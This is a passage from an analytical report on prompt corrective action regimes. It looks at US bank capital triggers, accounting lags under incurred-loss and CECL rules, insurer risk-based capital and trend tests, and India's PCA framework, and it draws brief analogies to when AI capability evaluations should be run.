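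The evidence on risk is weaker. When Aggarwal and Jacques measured risk by the share of risk-weighted assets, they found that both weaker groups had been adding risk in 1991, compared with well-capitalized banks, and reduced it in 1992 and 1993. Some economists had feared the opposite, that banks forced to hold more capital would make up for it by buying riskier assets. When Aggarwal and Jacques used bad loans instead, most of the effects were insignificant, and adequately capitalized banks seemed to take more risk in 1992. They also cautioned that the effect of PCA is hard to isolate because other parts of the 1991 Act and the final phase of the new international capital standards took effect at about the same time.

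The extra capital may have helped in the next crisis. *A Comparison of Small Bank Failures and FDIC Losses* (Balla, Mazur and colleagues, 2017) found that about 5.7 percent of small banks failed in the crisis that began in 2007, compared with 7.6 percent in the late 1980s. The lower rate was surprising because small banks had moved heavily into commercial property lending and the economic shocks were more severe. In a 2015 brief comparing the same two crises, the Richmond Fed credited higher capital with offsetting the risk from property lending.

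But the banks that did fail cost the insurer more than in the earlier crisis, and Balla and colleagues could not explain the increase by property lending or the size of the shocks. They concluded that the reforms did not seem to have reduced these losses. The Richmond Fed suggested that the accounting figures PCA uses as triggers might be part of the reason.

Fewer but costlier failures could mean that PCA saved the milder cases, as in the ten-bank example, or that supervisors closed the worst banks too late. Assuming that the banks were of similar size, the lower failure rate would have reduced the insurer's total cost only if the loss per failed bank rose by less than about a third. The inspectors general's figures for commercial banks of all sizes show a much larger rise, though for slightly different years.

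### The supervisors' defence

Supervisors told GAO that PCA was a useful backstop when other enforcement was slow, for example because a bank was contesting an order. It also helped state supervisors close banks despite pressure to wait. Many of these supervisors had little recent experience of closures, and the law gave them a procedure to follow. FDIC officials said that banks often kept capital well above the thresholds to avoid mandatory action.

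The officials who handle failed banks valued the 90-day deadline because it gave them and potential buyers time to examine a bank's books, which they said led to higher bids. Higher bids should mean lower losses at banks that went through PCA, and GAO's adjusted figures offer slight support for this. However, the same officials said that a failure's cost is largely fixed by the time the bank closes and that the method of sale changes it only "in the margin."

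In its written reply to GAO, the Federal Reserve conceded that PCA "is not effective in preventing cost to DIF," the Deposit Insurance Fund, but thought that orderly closures limited the fund's losses in the long run. It also argued that banks had failed to recover mainly because they could not raise capital during the crisis, and that more were doing so as conditions improved. The FDIC pointed out that nobody knew how large the losses would have been without PCA. This is a fair objection to treating GAO's results as a verdict on the law, but it does not show that the law reduced losses.

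Outside opinion was also divided. GAO surveyed supervisors, researchers and bankers, about half of them supervisors. Of the 28 who answered the questions about PCA's strengths, 27 agreed that it gave banks a reason to avoid or fix capital shortages, but 16 thought it made banks less likely to fail and 10 did not. Most wanted to change PCA, and few wanted to abolish it.

### The objection about recessions

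One industry group told GAO that PCA is procyclical, meaning it makes economic swings larger. Banks build up capital partly to absorb losses in bad times, but PCA penalizes them when that capital falls. The hypothetical bank in the previous section needed about $4.2 million in new capital to meet its minimum ratios after its second loss. If no investor would provide it, the bank could instead reduce its loans by about $53 million, or 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets. One bank doing this has little effect on the economy, but if hundreds do it at once, businesses lose credit, more borrowers default and the banks' losses grow. New investors may also avoid a troubled bank because they would lose their money if supervisors closed it.

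All four federal supervisors said that PCA was not suited to a decline as steep as the one in 2007 and 2008, and officials told the inspectors general that it worked better for individual banks in good times. GAO replied that periods of distress are the most important test. It suggested that higher thresholds could help banks recover when outside capital is scarce, because supervisors would step in while the banks still had more capital of their own. But higher thresholds would also lead supervisors to intervene at more healthy banks, and the Federal Reserve warned that some of the proposed changes could restrict lending too much.

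Some officials and an industry group also said that large banks short of capital were more likely than small ones to receive government help or extra time. GAO excluded 13 institutions that had received assistance and stayed open, so its loss figures cover only the banks that the government allowed to fail.

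## Why reported capital falls after the bank is already in trouble

PCA's triggers depend on book values, which fall only when a bank records a loss. A bank can record that loss a year or more after the loan or bond lost its value. At the banks that failed after 2007, book values were far above what the assets would have sold for.

### From a weak borrower to a lower capital ratio

Suppose a bank has lent $10 million to a company that owns an office building. In January the main tenant moves out, and the building's value drops to $6 million. The company keeps up its payments from savings until August, so the bank still reports the loan as sound. By November the company is 90 days behind, and the bank classifies the loan as nonperforming and stops counting the unpaid interest as income. In December the bank has the building appraised and books a $4 million provision, an expense for expected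 loan losses.

Even then, capital may not fall by much. If the bank earned $3 million from its other business that year, the provision uses up those profits and takes only $1 million from capital. The supervisor sees the new ratio in the quarterly report the bank files at the end of January, a year after the tenant left. *Monetary Tightening, Commercial Real Estate Distress, and US Bank Fragility* (Jiang, Matvos and colleagues, 2023) found that some banks lengthen the delay on purpose by extending loans to troubled borrowers.

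For many years, accounting rules added to the lag. Under the incurred-loss rule, a bank could book a provision only when a loss was probable and resulted from something that had already happened, so a bank that expected a recession could not provision for it in advance. Critics said losses therefore built up unrecorded in good years and then reduced capital in bad ones.

### Expected-loss accounting

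In 2016 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules, replaced the incurred-loss rule with a standard called current expected credit losses (CECL). It took effect in 2020 for large public banks and in 2023 for the rest. A bank must now use economic forecasts to estimate its losses over a loan's whole life, and book them when it makes the loan. If the office loan had a 2 percent chance of losing $4 million, the bank would book $80,000 at the start. If the tenant's departure raised the chance to 50 percent, the bank should increase that to $2 million in its March accounts, nine months before the old rule produced a provision. The bank will book the larger loss early only if it knows about the tenant's departure and revises its estimate.

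Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Current Expected Credit Losses (CECL) Standard and Banks’ Information Production*, tested whether banks recognised losses earlier under CECL. Using data from 2017 to 2021, they compared 150 banks that adopted CECL in January 2020 with 134 that still used the incurred-loss rule. The two groups' provisions had moved in parallel before 2020. Afterwards, the CECL banks raised provisions more in anticipation of growth in bad loans over the next two quarters. For each extra dollar of that growth per quarter, they set aside about 32 cents more than the comparison banks' experience would predict, or 51 cents counting the one-off adjustment on adoption. Kim and colleagues found this improvement in business, construction and commercial property loans, but not in mortgages and consumer loans, which banks mostly assess in bulk.

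This is good evidence that CECL shortened the lag, but only by months. The test covered two quarters ahead, while many of the examiners' warnings at GAO's 72 banks came a year or more ahead. Kim and colleagues also left out 53 banks that postponed adoption or adopted in a different quarter. Those that postponed tended to be smaller and less prepared, so the results probably overstate CECL's benefit. Supervisors also let banks spread CECL's effect on their regulatory capital over up to five years, which kept some of the earlier provisions out of the ratios that PCA uses.

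The ABA Banking Journal (2022), published by the American Bankers Association, denied that CECL had made loss estimates more responsive during the pandemic. Its main objection was that professional forecasters have a poor record of predicting economic changes, so provisions that depend on forecasts will be volatile. Events in 2020 partly support this. CECL banks' provisions jumped in the first quarter and then fell for more than a year as government aid reached borrowers. The banks could hardly have foreseen the aid, but a supervisor who had acted on the first-quarter figures would have restricted some sound banks. *Current Expected Credit Loss (CECL) Model and Analyst Forecasts* reports that analysts' forecasts of provisions also became less accurate and more dispersed under CECL.

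In the model in *CECL* (Mahieux, Sapra and Zhang, 2020), expected-loss accounting gives supervisors earlier but less precise information than incurred-loss accounting. This lets them step in before a weak bank takes on more risk, but it also causes false alarms. The journal version adds that banks respond in advance by making either safer or riskier loans, so the rule's benefits depend on that response as well as on how early the warning comes.

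### A well-capitalized bank with almost no capital

The hypothetical bank in the section on the PCA categories started with $1,000 million in assets and $60 million in Tier 1 capital. Suppose it has $700 million in loans and should expect to lose 8 percent of that, or $56 million. It has set aside $10 million for these losses, which its reported assets and capital already reflect. The other $46 million in expected losses does not appear in its accounts.

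- Reported capital: 60 / 1,000 = 6.0 percent of assets
- True capital: (60 − 46) / (1,000 − 46) = 14 / 954, or about 1.5 percent of assets

The bank's reported leverage ratio is above the 5 percent standard for a well-capitalized bank, but its true ratio is below the 2 percent level that triggers the 90-day deadline for closure. Suppose the bank books the unreported losses at $10 million a quarter and otherwise breaks even.

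| $ millions | Start | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss booked | – | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Reported capital | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 14 |
| Reported assets | 1,000 | 990 | 980 | 970 | 960 | 954 |
| Reported leverage ratio | 6.0% | 5.1% | 4.1% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| Category, by leverage ratio and tangible equity | Well capitalized | Well capitalized | Adequately capitalized | Under-capitalized | Significantly undercapitalized | Critically undercapitalized |

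The loans are no worse at the end than at the start, but the countdown to the closure deadline starts 15 months late, even if the supervisor complies fully with section 38. Meanwhile, the owners have little left to lose and good reason to gamble. The risk-based ratios would put the bank into the second and third categories a quarter sooner, but it would not reach the last category any earlier, because that category depends only on tangible equity. GAO concluded in 2011 that a bank may be unable to recover once it falls below PCA's capital standards, whatever its supervisor does.

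But "true" capital is an estimate. Each percentage point of error in the expected loss rate changes capital by $7 million, or about 0.7 percent of assets. If the loans eventually lose 5 percent instead of 8, the bank has $35 million in capital, or 3.6 percent of assets. It is then undercapitalized but far from insolvent, and closing it on the first estimate would have been a mistake. The calculation also ignores future interest, which could cover some of the losses if the bank charged its riskier borrowers enough.

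### Bonds and rising interest rates

Book values can also hide losses on bonds that are almost certain to be repaid. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5 percent a year on $100 will sell for about $76 if new bonds start to pay 4.5 percent. A bank that intends to keep the bond until it matures still records it at cost. A bank that classes the bond as available for sale shows the market value on its balance sheet, but in 2023 all but the largest US banks could leave the change in value out of their regulatory capital.

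The bank will get its $100 back if it waits, which is the argument for using cost and ignoring a temporary fall in price. But while it waits, it earns 1.5 percent and may have to pay depositors much more. The thrifts had the same problem with their mortgages in 1981.

Jiang, Matvos and colleagues (2023), in *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023*, estimated how much of this loss US banks had not recognized after the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from 0.08 percent to 4.57 percent in a year. They took each bank's loans and securities in early 2022, sorted by maturity, and applied the price changes of traded funds that hold similar assets. These loans and securities made up 72 percent of the banking system's $24 trillion in assets. By March 2023 the average bank's assets had lost 10 percent of their value, and the worst-hit 5 percent of banks had lost about 20 percent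 or more. In total, the banking system's assets were worth $2.2 trillion less than their book value, which is roughly as much as all the capital in the system.

The whole system was not necessarily insolvent, because many depositors accept less than the market rate, and their deposits become more valuable to a bank as rates rise. Jiang and colleagues did not subtract this gain from their estimate of asset losses. They argue that the gain lasts only as long as the depositors stay, so it can disappear when the bank most needs it.

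The asset losses alone were also a poor guide to which banks would fail. Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender that failed in a run in March 2023, had smaller unrecognized losses than about 500 other banks, but only 1 percent of banks relied more on uninsured deposits. By early 2024, only a few of the banks that Jiang and colleagues considered at risk had failed, though government intervention may have saved others. Capital ratios were even less useful as a warning. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend, both had strong capital measures in 2022, according to GAO's *After 2023 Bank Failures* (2025).

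Large unrealized losses returned in 2026. When the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds rose from 4.44 percent to 5.29 percent in the third quarter, banks' unrealized losses on securities grew from $326.7 billion to $486 billion, according to EconoTimes (2026). The FDIC still described the industry's capital as strong. Accumulated unrealized losses reached 15 percent of common equity Tier 1 capital at the regional banks tracked in *US regionals take $18bn AOCI hit in Q3* (Walker, 2026). Jiang and colleagues' total was much larger than the FDIC's partly because they also revalued loans, whereas the FDIC's *Quarterly Banking Profile* counts unrealized losses only on securities.

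Recording all these assets at market value would remove the lag, but governments have been unwilling to insist on it in a crisis. The Bank of England's *Accounting for bank uncertainty* describes how market-value rules spread in the boom before 2007, when they increased banks' reported profits. Once prices fell, President Bush gave the US securities regulator authority to suspend the rules, but it never did.

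### Share prices as a trigger

Another option is to use the stock market's valuation of the bank instead of its accounts. *Capital Discipline* (Haldane, 2011) examined 33 large international banks in the period before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. Haldane, then in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England, defined a "crisis" group as the 15 that failed, needed government capital or sold themselves in distress that autumn.

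The two groups had reported nearly the same Tier 1 ratios beforehand, and the crisis banks' were if anything slightly higher. But over the two years before Lehman's collapse, the ratio of the shares' market value to total assets was about 5 percentage points lower at the crisis banks than at the other banks. The crisis banks' market ratio began to fall in April 2007, 17 months before the collapse.

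Haldane then tested a trigger for each measure. A false alarm was a day when a bank was below the trigger but had no crisis in the following year. A crisis counted as missed if the bank did not fall below the trigger between one year and one month before it.

| Measure | Trigger | False alarms (share of days) | Missed crises (share of crisis banks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported Tier 1 ratio | 8% | 50% | 43% |
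| Market value of shares to total assets | 5% | 21% | 5% |
| Market value of shares to debt | 5% | 20% | 11% |
| Market value of shares to book value of equity | 1.2 | 10% | 11% |

Reported capital did about as well as chance. The gap is wide enough to take seriously, but Haldane tested the triggers on the same banks and the same crisis he used to choose them. With only 15 crisis banks, one or two more misses would also change the rates considerably. The grouping is debatable too, since it counts Goldman Sachs as a crisis bank but not Barclays or Deutsche Bank.

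Even on these favorable figures, a trigger based on the ratio of market value to total assets gave a false alarm on a fifth of days, although Haldane had smoothed prices over 30 days. The consultancy FedFin, which proposed market value as a PCA trigger after the 2023 failures, conceded that a fall in share price alone may mean little, and put more weight on a slow decline to well below book value.

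A market trigger can also cause the fall it is meant to detect. If supervisors banned dividends whenever a bank's shares were worth less than 5 percent of its assets, shareholders might sell at 5.5 percent to avoid the ban, and their selling could push the bank over the line. Short-sellers, who profit when a share falls, could try to push the price down deliberately. Haldane thought that averaging prices over 30 days would make such attacks costly, and that a price that had fallen too far would recover. But he was proposing the trigger for bonds that convert into shares, whose holders would benefit from the recovery, while a bank that supervisors had already closed would not. Market triggers therefore suit mild, reversible restrictions better than closure.

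Share prices can also be misleading. In Jiang and colleagues' model, a bank's shares can rise with interest rates as long as investors expect depositors to stay, even though the bank is becoming more exposed to a run. Most of the 4,205 insured US banks are small and have no actively traded shares, so supervisors would need another measure for them.

### Counting the steps

A proposed trigger can be tested by counting the steps between the hazard and the measurement that sets it off. At a bank, the hazard begins with careless lending. Then a borrower weakens, payments stop, the bank classifies the loan as troubled, a provision uses up profits, capital falls, and the bank reports the new ratio. Rapid growth in risky loans appears early in this sequence, late payments appear around the middle, and the fall in capital comes almost at the end. Each step takes time, and several depend on the judgment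 of managers who would prefer not to report a loss. An earlier trigger gives supervisors more time but causes more false alarms, since many weak borrowers recover and many risky loans are repaid.

AI regulation would have a similar delay if a government restricted a developer only after investigators had traced serious cyberattacks to its model. By then, the model would have gained the ability, the developer would have made it available, someone would have misused it, and a victim would have noticed. A capability evaluation can detect the danger at the first step, but if the developer runs it only just before public release, its own staff may already have been using the model for months.

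## Adding other triggers: US insurance and Indian banking

Congress left GAO's tripwires for bad loans, earnings and management out of section 38, but US insurance regulators and the Reserve Bank of India use some similar triggers in their own systems of graduated intervention. An insurer can reach the first level of intervention if its capital is falling quickly or it loses too much on its policies. An Indian bank can reach any level if too many of its loans have gone bad.

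### Risk-based capital for insurers

The states supervise US insurers, and their regulators write common rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Until the early 1990s, each state set a fixed minimum for capital that ignored an insurer's size and risks. These minimums averaged around $2 million, according to Harrington (2003), in *Capital Adequacy in Insurance and Reinsurance*. NAIC's *Risk-Based Capital* cites a GAO count of 176 life and health insurers that became insolvent between 1975 and 1990, four-fifths of them after 1982. NAIC responded to the rise in failures with a formula that sets each insurer's requirement according to its risks. The formula applied to life insurers from 1993, to property and casualty insurers from 1994 and to health insurers from 1998.

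In Harrington's simplified version of the formula for property and casualty insurers, the company multiplies its bonds, shares, unpaid claims, premiums and other items by set risk factors to get a dollar charge for each type of risk. It then squares most of the charges, adds them up and takes the square root, because the losses are unlikely to happen all at once. For example, charges of $120 million and $160 million combine to $200 million instead of $280 million. Half of that total, $100 million, is the "authorized control level," and every trigger is a multiple of it. Fast premium growth increases the charges, so an insurer that expands quickly needs more capital before it has lost any money.

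The current instructions, in NAIC's *RBC Proposal Form* (2025), set out four levels.

| Capital as a share of the authorized control level | Name of the level | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| 150% to 200% | Company action | The insurer sends its home state's commissioner a recovery plan, and the commissioner decides whether it is satisfactory |
| 100% to 150% | Regulatory action | The insurer sends a plan, and the commissioner examines the company and orders corrections |
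| 70% to 100% | Authorized control | The commissioner may take control of the insurer |
| Below 70% | Mandatory control | The commissioner must take control of the insurer |

Property and casualty insurers have 45 days to submit the plan, as US banks generally do. Rules published by the Wisconsin State Legislature require the plan to explain what went wrong and to project the insurer's results for the current year and at least four more, with and without the proposed corrections. An insurer whose authorized control level is $100 million must submit a plan to its commissioner when its capital drops below $200 million, and the commissioner must take over when its capital drops below $70 million.

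This ladder is less automatic than PCA. An undercapitalized bank has to stop paying dividends and limit its growth as soon as it has notice of its category. An insurer at the company action level only has to write a plan, and any limits on its business come from that plan or from the commissioner's later orders. The insurance process is also more private. NAIC's *Risk-Based Capital Preamble* explains that regulators keep an insurer's calculations and recovery plan confidential, and that state laws generally restrict insurers from using their ratios to compare themselves with competitors. Confidentiality reduces the risk that a warning will set off a run, but it makes it harder for outsiders to see whether a commissioner is delaying.

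### The trend test

An insurer with more than 200 percent of its authorized control level would normally face no action. The trend test makes an exception for insurers between 200 and 300 percent whose position is getting worse. For a life insurer, it works like this:

1. Subtract the authorized control level from the insurer's capital. Do this for the current year, the previous year and three years ago. The result is the insurer's margin.
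2. Calculate how much the margin fell in the past year, and how much it fell per year on average over the past three years.
3. Subtract the larger of these two figures from the insurer's current capital.
4. If the result is less than 190 percent of the current authorized control level, the insurer must submit a recovery plan.

Suppose that a life insurer reports the following figures.

| $ millions | Three years ago | Last year | This year |
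|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 300 | 290 | 240 |
| Authorized control level | 85 | 95 | 100 |
| Margin | 215 | 195 | 140 |
| Capital as a share of the authorized control level | 353% | 305% | 240% |

The margin fell by $55 million in the past year and by an average of $25 million a year over three years. The test assumes the larger fall will happen again, which would leave the insurer with $185 million. That is less than $190 million, so the insurer must submit a plan now. Without the test, it would not have had to act until the next annual report, when another fall of $55 million would take it to 185 percent.

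The test helps most when capital falls at about this speed. If the insurer lost a steady $15 million a year and its authorized control level stayed at $100 million, it would not fail the test until its capital dropped below $205 million, just above the ordinary trigger. The test can also miss a sudden collapse. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Property/Casualty Insurance Company Insolvencies* (2010) describes an insurer whose ratio fell from 486 percent in 2001 to 114 percent in 2002. In one year it went from facing no action to the regulatory action level, skipping the range where a trend test applies.

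Property and casualty insurers and health insurers face a different test, based on earnings. It uses the combined ratio, which is an insurer's claims and expenses divided by its premiums. A ratio above 100 percent means the insurer is losing money on its policies. Within the same 200 to 300 percent range, the company action level is triggered by a combined ratio above 120 percent for property and casualty insurers and above 105 percent for health insurers. These tests are closer to GAO's tripwires than anything in section 38, but they apply only to insurers already in the range just above the first capital trigger.

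Regulators have widened that range over time. Its upper limit for life insurers used to be 250 percent, and the Alabama Legislature's *SB126* was one of the state bills written to raise it to 300 percent. A trend test could also be applied to an indicator that rises with danger, such as a model's scores on a capability evaluation, but developers would have to repeat the same evaluation often enough to show a trend.

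### How many failing insurers the formula identified

The NAIC warns in its instructions that "weak companies often do pass" the test. Usually, about 98.5 percent of property and casualty insurers face no action. By Harrington's figures, the median insurer in 1999 had capital of about 6.5 times its authorized control level, so most could have lost more than two-thirds of their capital before reaching the first action level.

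*Insolvency Experience, Risk-Based Capital, and Prompt Corrective Action in Property-Liability Insurance*, by Cummins, Harrington and Klein, tested the formula on insurers that had failed shortly before it took effect. It used 1989–91 data to calculate ratios for these companies and for others that survived until at least September 1993. Fewer than half of the failed insurers had ratios low enough to require any action. The formula was even worse at predicting the failures of large insurers, which cost the most. The charge for unpaid claims made up half of the industry's required capital but had almost no power to predict failure. Changing the weights and accounting for an insurer's size and form of ownership improved the predictions considerably.

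This study could only test the formula as a predictor. Insurers had no reason to manage their ratios in 1989, and some weak companies may since have raised capital because of the formula. Even so, missing more than half the failures is a poor result for a measure designed to make regulators intervene early.

Regulators already had a better predictor than risk-based capital in NAIC's Financial Analysis Tracking System (FAST), which scores insurers on a range of financial ratios. *Risk-Based Capital and Solvency Screening in Property-Liability Insurance* (Grace, Harrington and Klein, 1998) compared the two methods. When both wrongly classed the same share of strong insurers as weak, FAST correctly identified more of the weak ones. The paper found limited evidence that using both methods was better than using FAST alone. Harrington's later review concluded that adding the risk-based capital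 ratio did not seem to improve the monitoring systems' forecasts, and that the ratio was not much more accurate than dividing an insurer's capital by its premiums.

Cummins, Grace and Phillips (1999), in *Regulatory Solvency Prediction in Property-Liability Insurance*, also found that FAST predicted insolvencies over the following three years better than risk-based capital. Adding a simulation of each insurer's future cash flows improved the predictions further. Risk-based capital, the measure with legal force, was therefore the weakest predictor of the three. One reason to accept this is that a company can more easily challenge a takeover based on a complicated score or a simulation than one based on a published formula. Regulators can use a better predictor to decide which insurers to examine and keep risk-based capital as the trigger for compulsory action, but then they can still delay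 acting on what they find.

Harrington thought the low requirements were an advantage. Policyholders have more reason than insured depositors to choose a safe company, because state guarantees cover them only in part, and a low threshold interferes with few sound insurers. This argument is stronger for property insurance than for life insurance, where customers may be able to cash in their policies, making a run possible.

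The formula's later record looks better. Twenty-two life insurers became insolvent in 1993 and 1994, but the average since then has been less than one a year, according to *A 30-Year Retrospective of Risk-Based Capital* (Cramer, 2025). Cramer, a retired chief actuary, judges that the formula and improvements to accounting for insurers' reserves have together "fared well." But he notes that the economy was mild for much of the period, and he believes many insolvencies come from poor management decisions, which the formula hardly measures. Business risk makes up only about 5 percent of life insurers' required capital. Large insurers must now send regulators a confidential assessment of their own risks at least once a year, which covers some of this gap without adding another trigger.

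### When the insurer's own estimates are wrong

An insurer that underestimates its future claims overstates its capital, much as a bank does when it is slow to record loan losses. The American Academy of Actuaries reviewed the 30 property and casualty insurers whose 2001 estimates needed the largest increases in dollar terms a year later. Nine would have been insolvent in 2001 if they had known and recorded the eventual cost of their claims, and at least 11 more would have been at an action level. The rating agency A.M. Best had rated 22 of the 30 A or better.

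Yet 24 of the 30 were still selling insurance and free of financial difficulty when the actuaries reported in 2010. So at least 14 of the 20 companies that accurate figures would have flagged recovered anyway. Many had large parent companies and claims that would not come due for years, which gave them time to rebuild their capital. If a regulator had seized all nine insolvent companies in 2001, it would have closed at least three that later recovered.

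PHL Variable, a life insurer in Connecticut, did not recover. The rating agency S&P cut its rating from BB to CCC+ in June 2019, and PHL stopped writing new policies that year, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Conn. Insurance Dept. answers questions on PHL Variable's $2.2B plight*. The state put the company under administrative supervision in March 2023 and took control of it in May 2024, nearly five years after the downgrade. By then, PHL's debts exceeded its assets by about $900 million, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *A decade in decline*.

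The shortfall then grew. In InsuranceNewsNet's *Q and A*, the insurance department's general counsel said this was partly because regulators had raised PHL's reserves after testing its future cash flows and had stopped allowing certain accounting practices that they had permitted before the takeover. Permitting those practices resembled the 1980s rules that let insolvent thrifts count goodwill as capital. Audited accounts put the capital of PHL and its subsidiaries at minus $2.294 billion, according to *PHL Audit Shows $6B In Liabilities, $2.3B Negative Surplus Amid Rehabilitation* (Mealey's, 2026). The Hartford Business Journal's *PHL Variable liquidation now expected in 2027* reports that the state had given up on a rescue by January 2026 and now expects to liquidate the company in 2027.

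Regulators can also act on grounds other than the formula, but they may then have to persuade a court. In September 2026 South Carolina's insurance director asked a judge for control of Atlantic Coast Life and a related reinsurer, calling them "financially hazardous." The petition alleged that they had overstated the value of assets and had not fully disclosed investments in affiliated companies (Rajbhandari, 2026, *A-Cap Insurers Face South Carolina Claim They're 'Financially Hazardous'*). It also stated that Atlantic Coast's capital had fallen by 42 percent in six months, as customers cashed out $463 million of annuities. Insurers file their risk-based capital reports once a year, so a fall that fast can happen entirely between two reports.

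The companies' owner has fought the takeover. A judge refused to let the state freeze policy withdrawals, ruling that the court had no authority to allow a freeze at that stage, as Insurance Journal's *SC Judge Blocks Commissioner's Moratorium on Atlantic Coast Life Policy Surrenders* (2026) reports. The state may be wrong about the companies' finances, but if it is right, customers can keep withdrawing money during the dispute at the expense of those who stay.

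### India's bad-loan trigger

The Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank and bank supervisor, introduced its own version of PCA in 2002. It tightened the framework in April 2017 and revised it again in November 2021, effective January 2022. A bank enters the framework if it breaches any one of the thresholds, which in the 2021 version are as follows.

| Measure | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
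|---|---|---|---|
| Total capital to risk-weighted assets | below 11.5%, down to 9% | below 9%, down to 7.5% | below 7.5% |
| Common equity Tier 1 to risk-weighted assets | below 8%, down to 6.375% | below 6.375%, down to 4.875% | below 4.875% |
| Net bad loans to net loans | 6% to below 9% | 9% to below 12% | 12% or more |
| Leverage ratio, for most banks | below 3.5%, down to 3% | below 3%, down to 2.5% | below 2.5% |

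The capital thresholds include a buffer of 2.5 percentage points above the basic minimums, so a bank can enter level 1 while still meeting those minimums. The largest banks have a leverage minimum of 4 percent, and their thresholds are half a point higher.

At level 1, the bank faces restrictions on dividends, and its owners must bring in capital. Level 2 also restricts opening branches, and level 3 also restricts capital spending other than technology upgrades. At any level, the Reserve Bank can choose further measures from a long list, including limits on lending. The mandatory restrictions are milder than those in the US, and no level requires the Reserve Bank to close a bank by a deadline.

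Net bad loans are nonperforming loans minus the bank's provisions for them. A bank that has barely provided for its losses can therefore breach this threshold before its capital falls. Suppose a bank has 100 billion rupees of loans, of which 10 billion are bad, and provisions of 3 billion. Its net bad-loan ratio is 7 / 97, or 7.2 percent, which puts it at level 1.

If the bank then doubles its provisions to 6 billion rupees, the ratio falls to 4 / 94, or 4.3 percent, and the bank no longer breaches this threshold. But the extra 3 billion must come out of its profits or capital. Delaying provisions therefore leaves a bank with a high bad-loan ratio, while making them may leave it with low capital. A bank can still avoid both triggers by not classifying the loans as bad.

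The 2017 framework also had a profitability test. Two consecutive years of losses put a bank at level 1, three at level 2 and four at level 3. The Reserve Bank dropped this test in 2021, although it still considers whether a bank's profits are sustainable before releasing the bank from the framework. There is a good argument for the change. Banks that recognize bad loans must make provisions, which cause losses, so the test penalized banks for recognizing loans they had hidden for years. But a bank with a failing business can now stay outside the framework for as long as its capital lasts.

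The Reserve Bank has since extended similar frameworks to other lenders, including finance companies from October 2022 and larger urban cooperative banks from April 2025.

### The dispute over state-owned banks

In 2015, the Reserve Bank began a review of banks' loans that forced them to acknowledge far more bad debt. By early 2018, the Reserve Bank had placed 11 of the 21 state-owned banks under PCA. It imposed more than the mandatory restrictions on some of them, and in May 2018 it barred Dena Bank from making new loans.

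The government owned these banks and faced an election in 2019. It argued that the restrictions were depriving small businesses of credit, and pressed the Reserve Bank to relax them. In a speech in October 2018, Viral Acharya, a deputy governor, defended the framework as essential to financial stability. The government opened consultations under a law that lets it give the Reserve Bank directions, and PCA was among the subjects in dispute. In November the Reserve Bank's board referred the issue to its supervisory committee. Urjit Patel, the governor, resigned in December, citing personal reasons.

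Five of the 11 banks left the framework in January and February 2019. One of them, Oriental Bank of Commerce, had a net bad-loan ratio of 7.15 percent in its latest published accounts, above the 6 percent threshold. The Reserve Bank explained that it let the bank leave because the government had since put in enough capital for the bank to bring the ratio below 6 percent. Dena Bank and United Bank of India merged into other state-owned banks while still under PCA. IDBI Bank left in March 2021, UCO Bank and Indian Overseas Bank left that September, and Central Bank of India was the last to leave, in September 2022.

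None of the 11 banks collapsed, but that is weak evidence that the restrictions worked. The government put about 3.1 trillion rupees (more than $40 billion) into state-owned banks between 2016–17 and 2020–21, and it would probably have rescued any of them. The restrictions may have stopped weak banks from adding bad loans while they waited for the money, but that effect is hard to separate from the effect of the money.

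### Yes Bank and Lakshmi Vilas Bank

Two private banks are a harder test, because the government had not been supplying their capital. Yes Bank, one of India's largest private lenders, collapsed without ever entering the framework. It reported about 20 billion rupees of bad loans for the year to March 2017, but the Reserve Bank's inspectors found about 84 billion. The Reserve Bank later forced out Yes Bank's chief executive by refusing to extend his term. In September 2019 Yes Bank still reported a common equity ratio of 8.7 percent and net bad loans of 4.35 percent, neither of which breached a threshold.

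In March 2020 the authorities froze the bank and limited withdrawals to 50,000 rupees per depositor. Its delayed accounts for December 2019 showed that bad loans before provisions had jumped to nearly 19 percent of all loans, and that common equity had dropped to 0.6 percent of risk-weighted assets. Net bad loans were 5.97 percent, still just below the threshold, because the bank had finally made large provisions. A group led by State Bank of India rescued it. The bad-loan trigger failed because it relied on the bank's own loan classifications, even though inspectors had caught the bank understating its bad loans more than two years earlier.

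Lakshmi Vilas Bank, a smaller lender in southern India, entered the framework in September 2019. It had too little capital, net bad loans of about 7.5 percent and two years of losses. The restrictions could not raise the capital it needed, and the Reserve Bank turned down its planned merger with a housing finance company. By September 2020 its total capital ratio was below zero. In November the authorities froze withdrawals and merged the bank into the Indian arm of DBS, a Singapore bank. Depositors kept their money, but shareholders lost everything. In the US, a bank that weak would already have been under the 90-day deadline for closure.

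### GAO's case for noncapital triggers in the US

GAO has continued to argue for triggers based on something other than capital. For its 2011 report, it asked 29 experts how to improve PCA, then asked them to rate the resulting options for impact and feasibility. Twenty-three wanted to change PCA. Their favorite option was to build a broader measure of each bank's risk into the capital categories, followed by raising the capital thresholds. Adding another trigger, such as asset quality or the concentration of a bank's loans, came third.

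GAO also tested whether other measures could predict bank failures one to two years ahead, using data from 2006 to 2010. Measures of asset quality and liquidity were important predictors, and were better than the capital categories at identifying the banks that failed without going through PCA. Supervisors had usually seen the trouble too, as more than 80 percent of the failed banks had been on a watch list, for more than a year on average. But in many cases supervisors took no enforcement action, or took it only in the final days before the bank failed or entered PCA. An extra trigger would have helped mainly by forcing supervisors to act on problems they already knew about.

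The failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank in 2023 strengthened this argument. GAO reported in March 2024 that supervisors had identified problems at the two banks as early as 2018 but did not escalate in time. From 2019 to 2021, Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew by 198 percent and Signature's by 134 percent, while the median growth at 19 similar banks was 33 percent. GAO recommended that Congress consider noncapital triggers, which could be based on interest rate risk, asset concentration or poor management.

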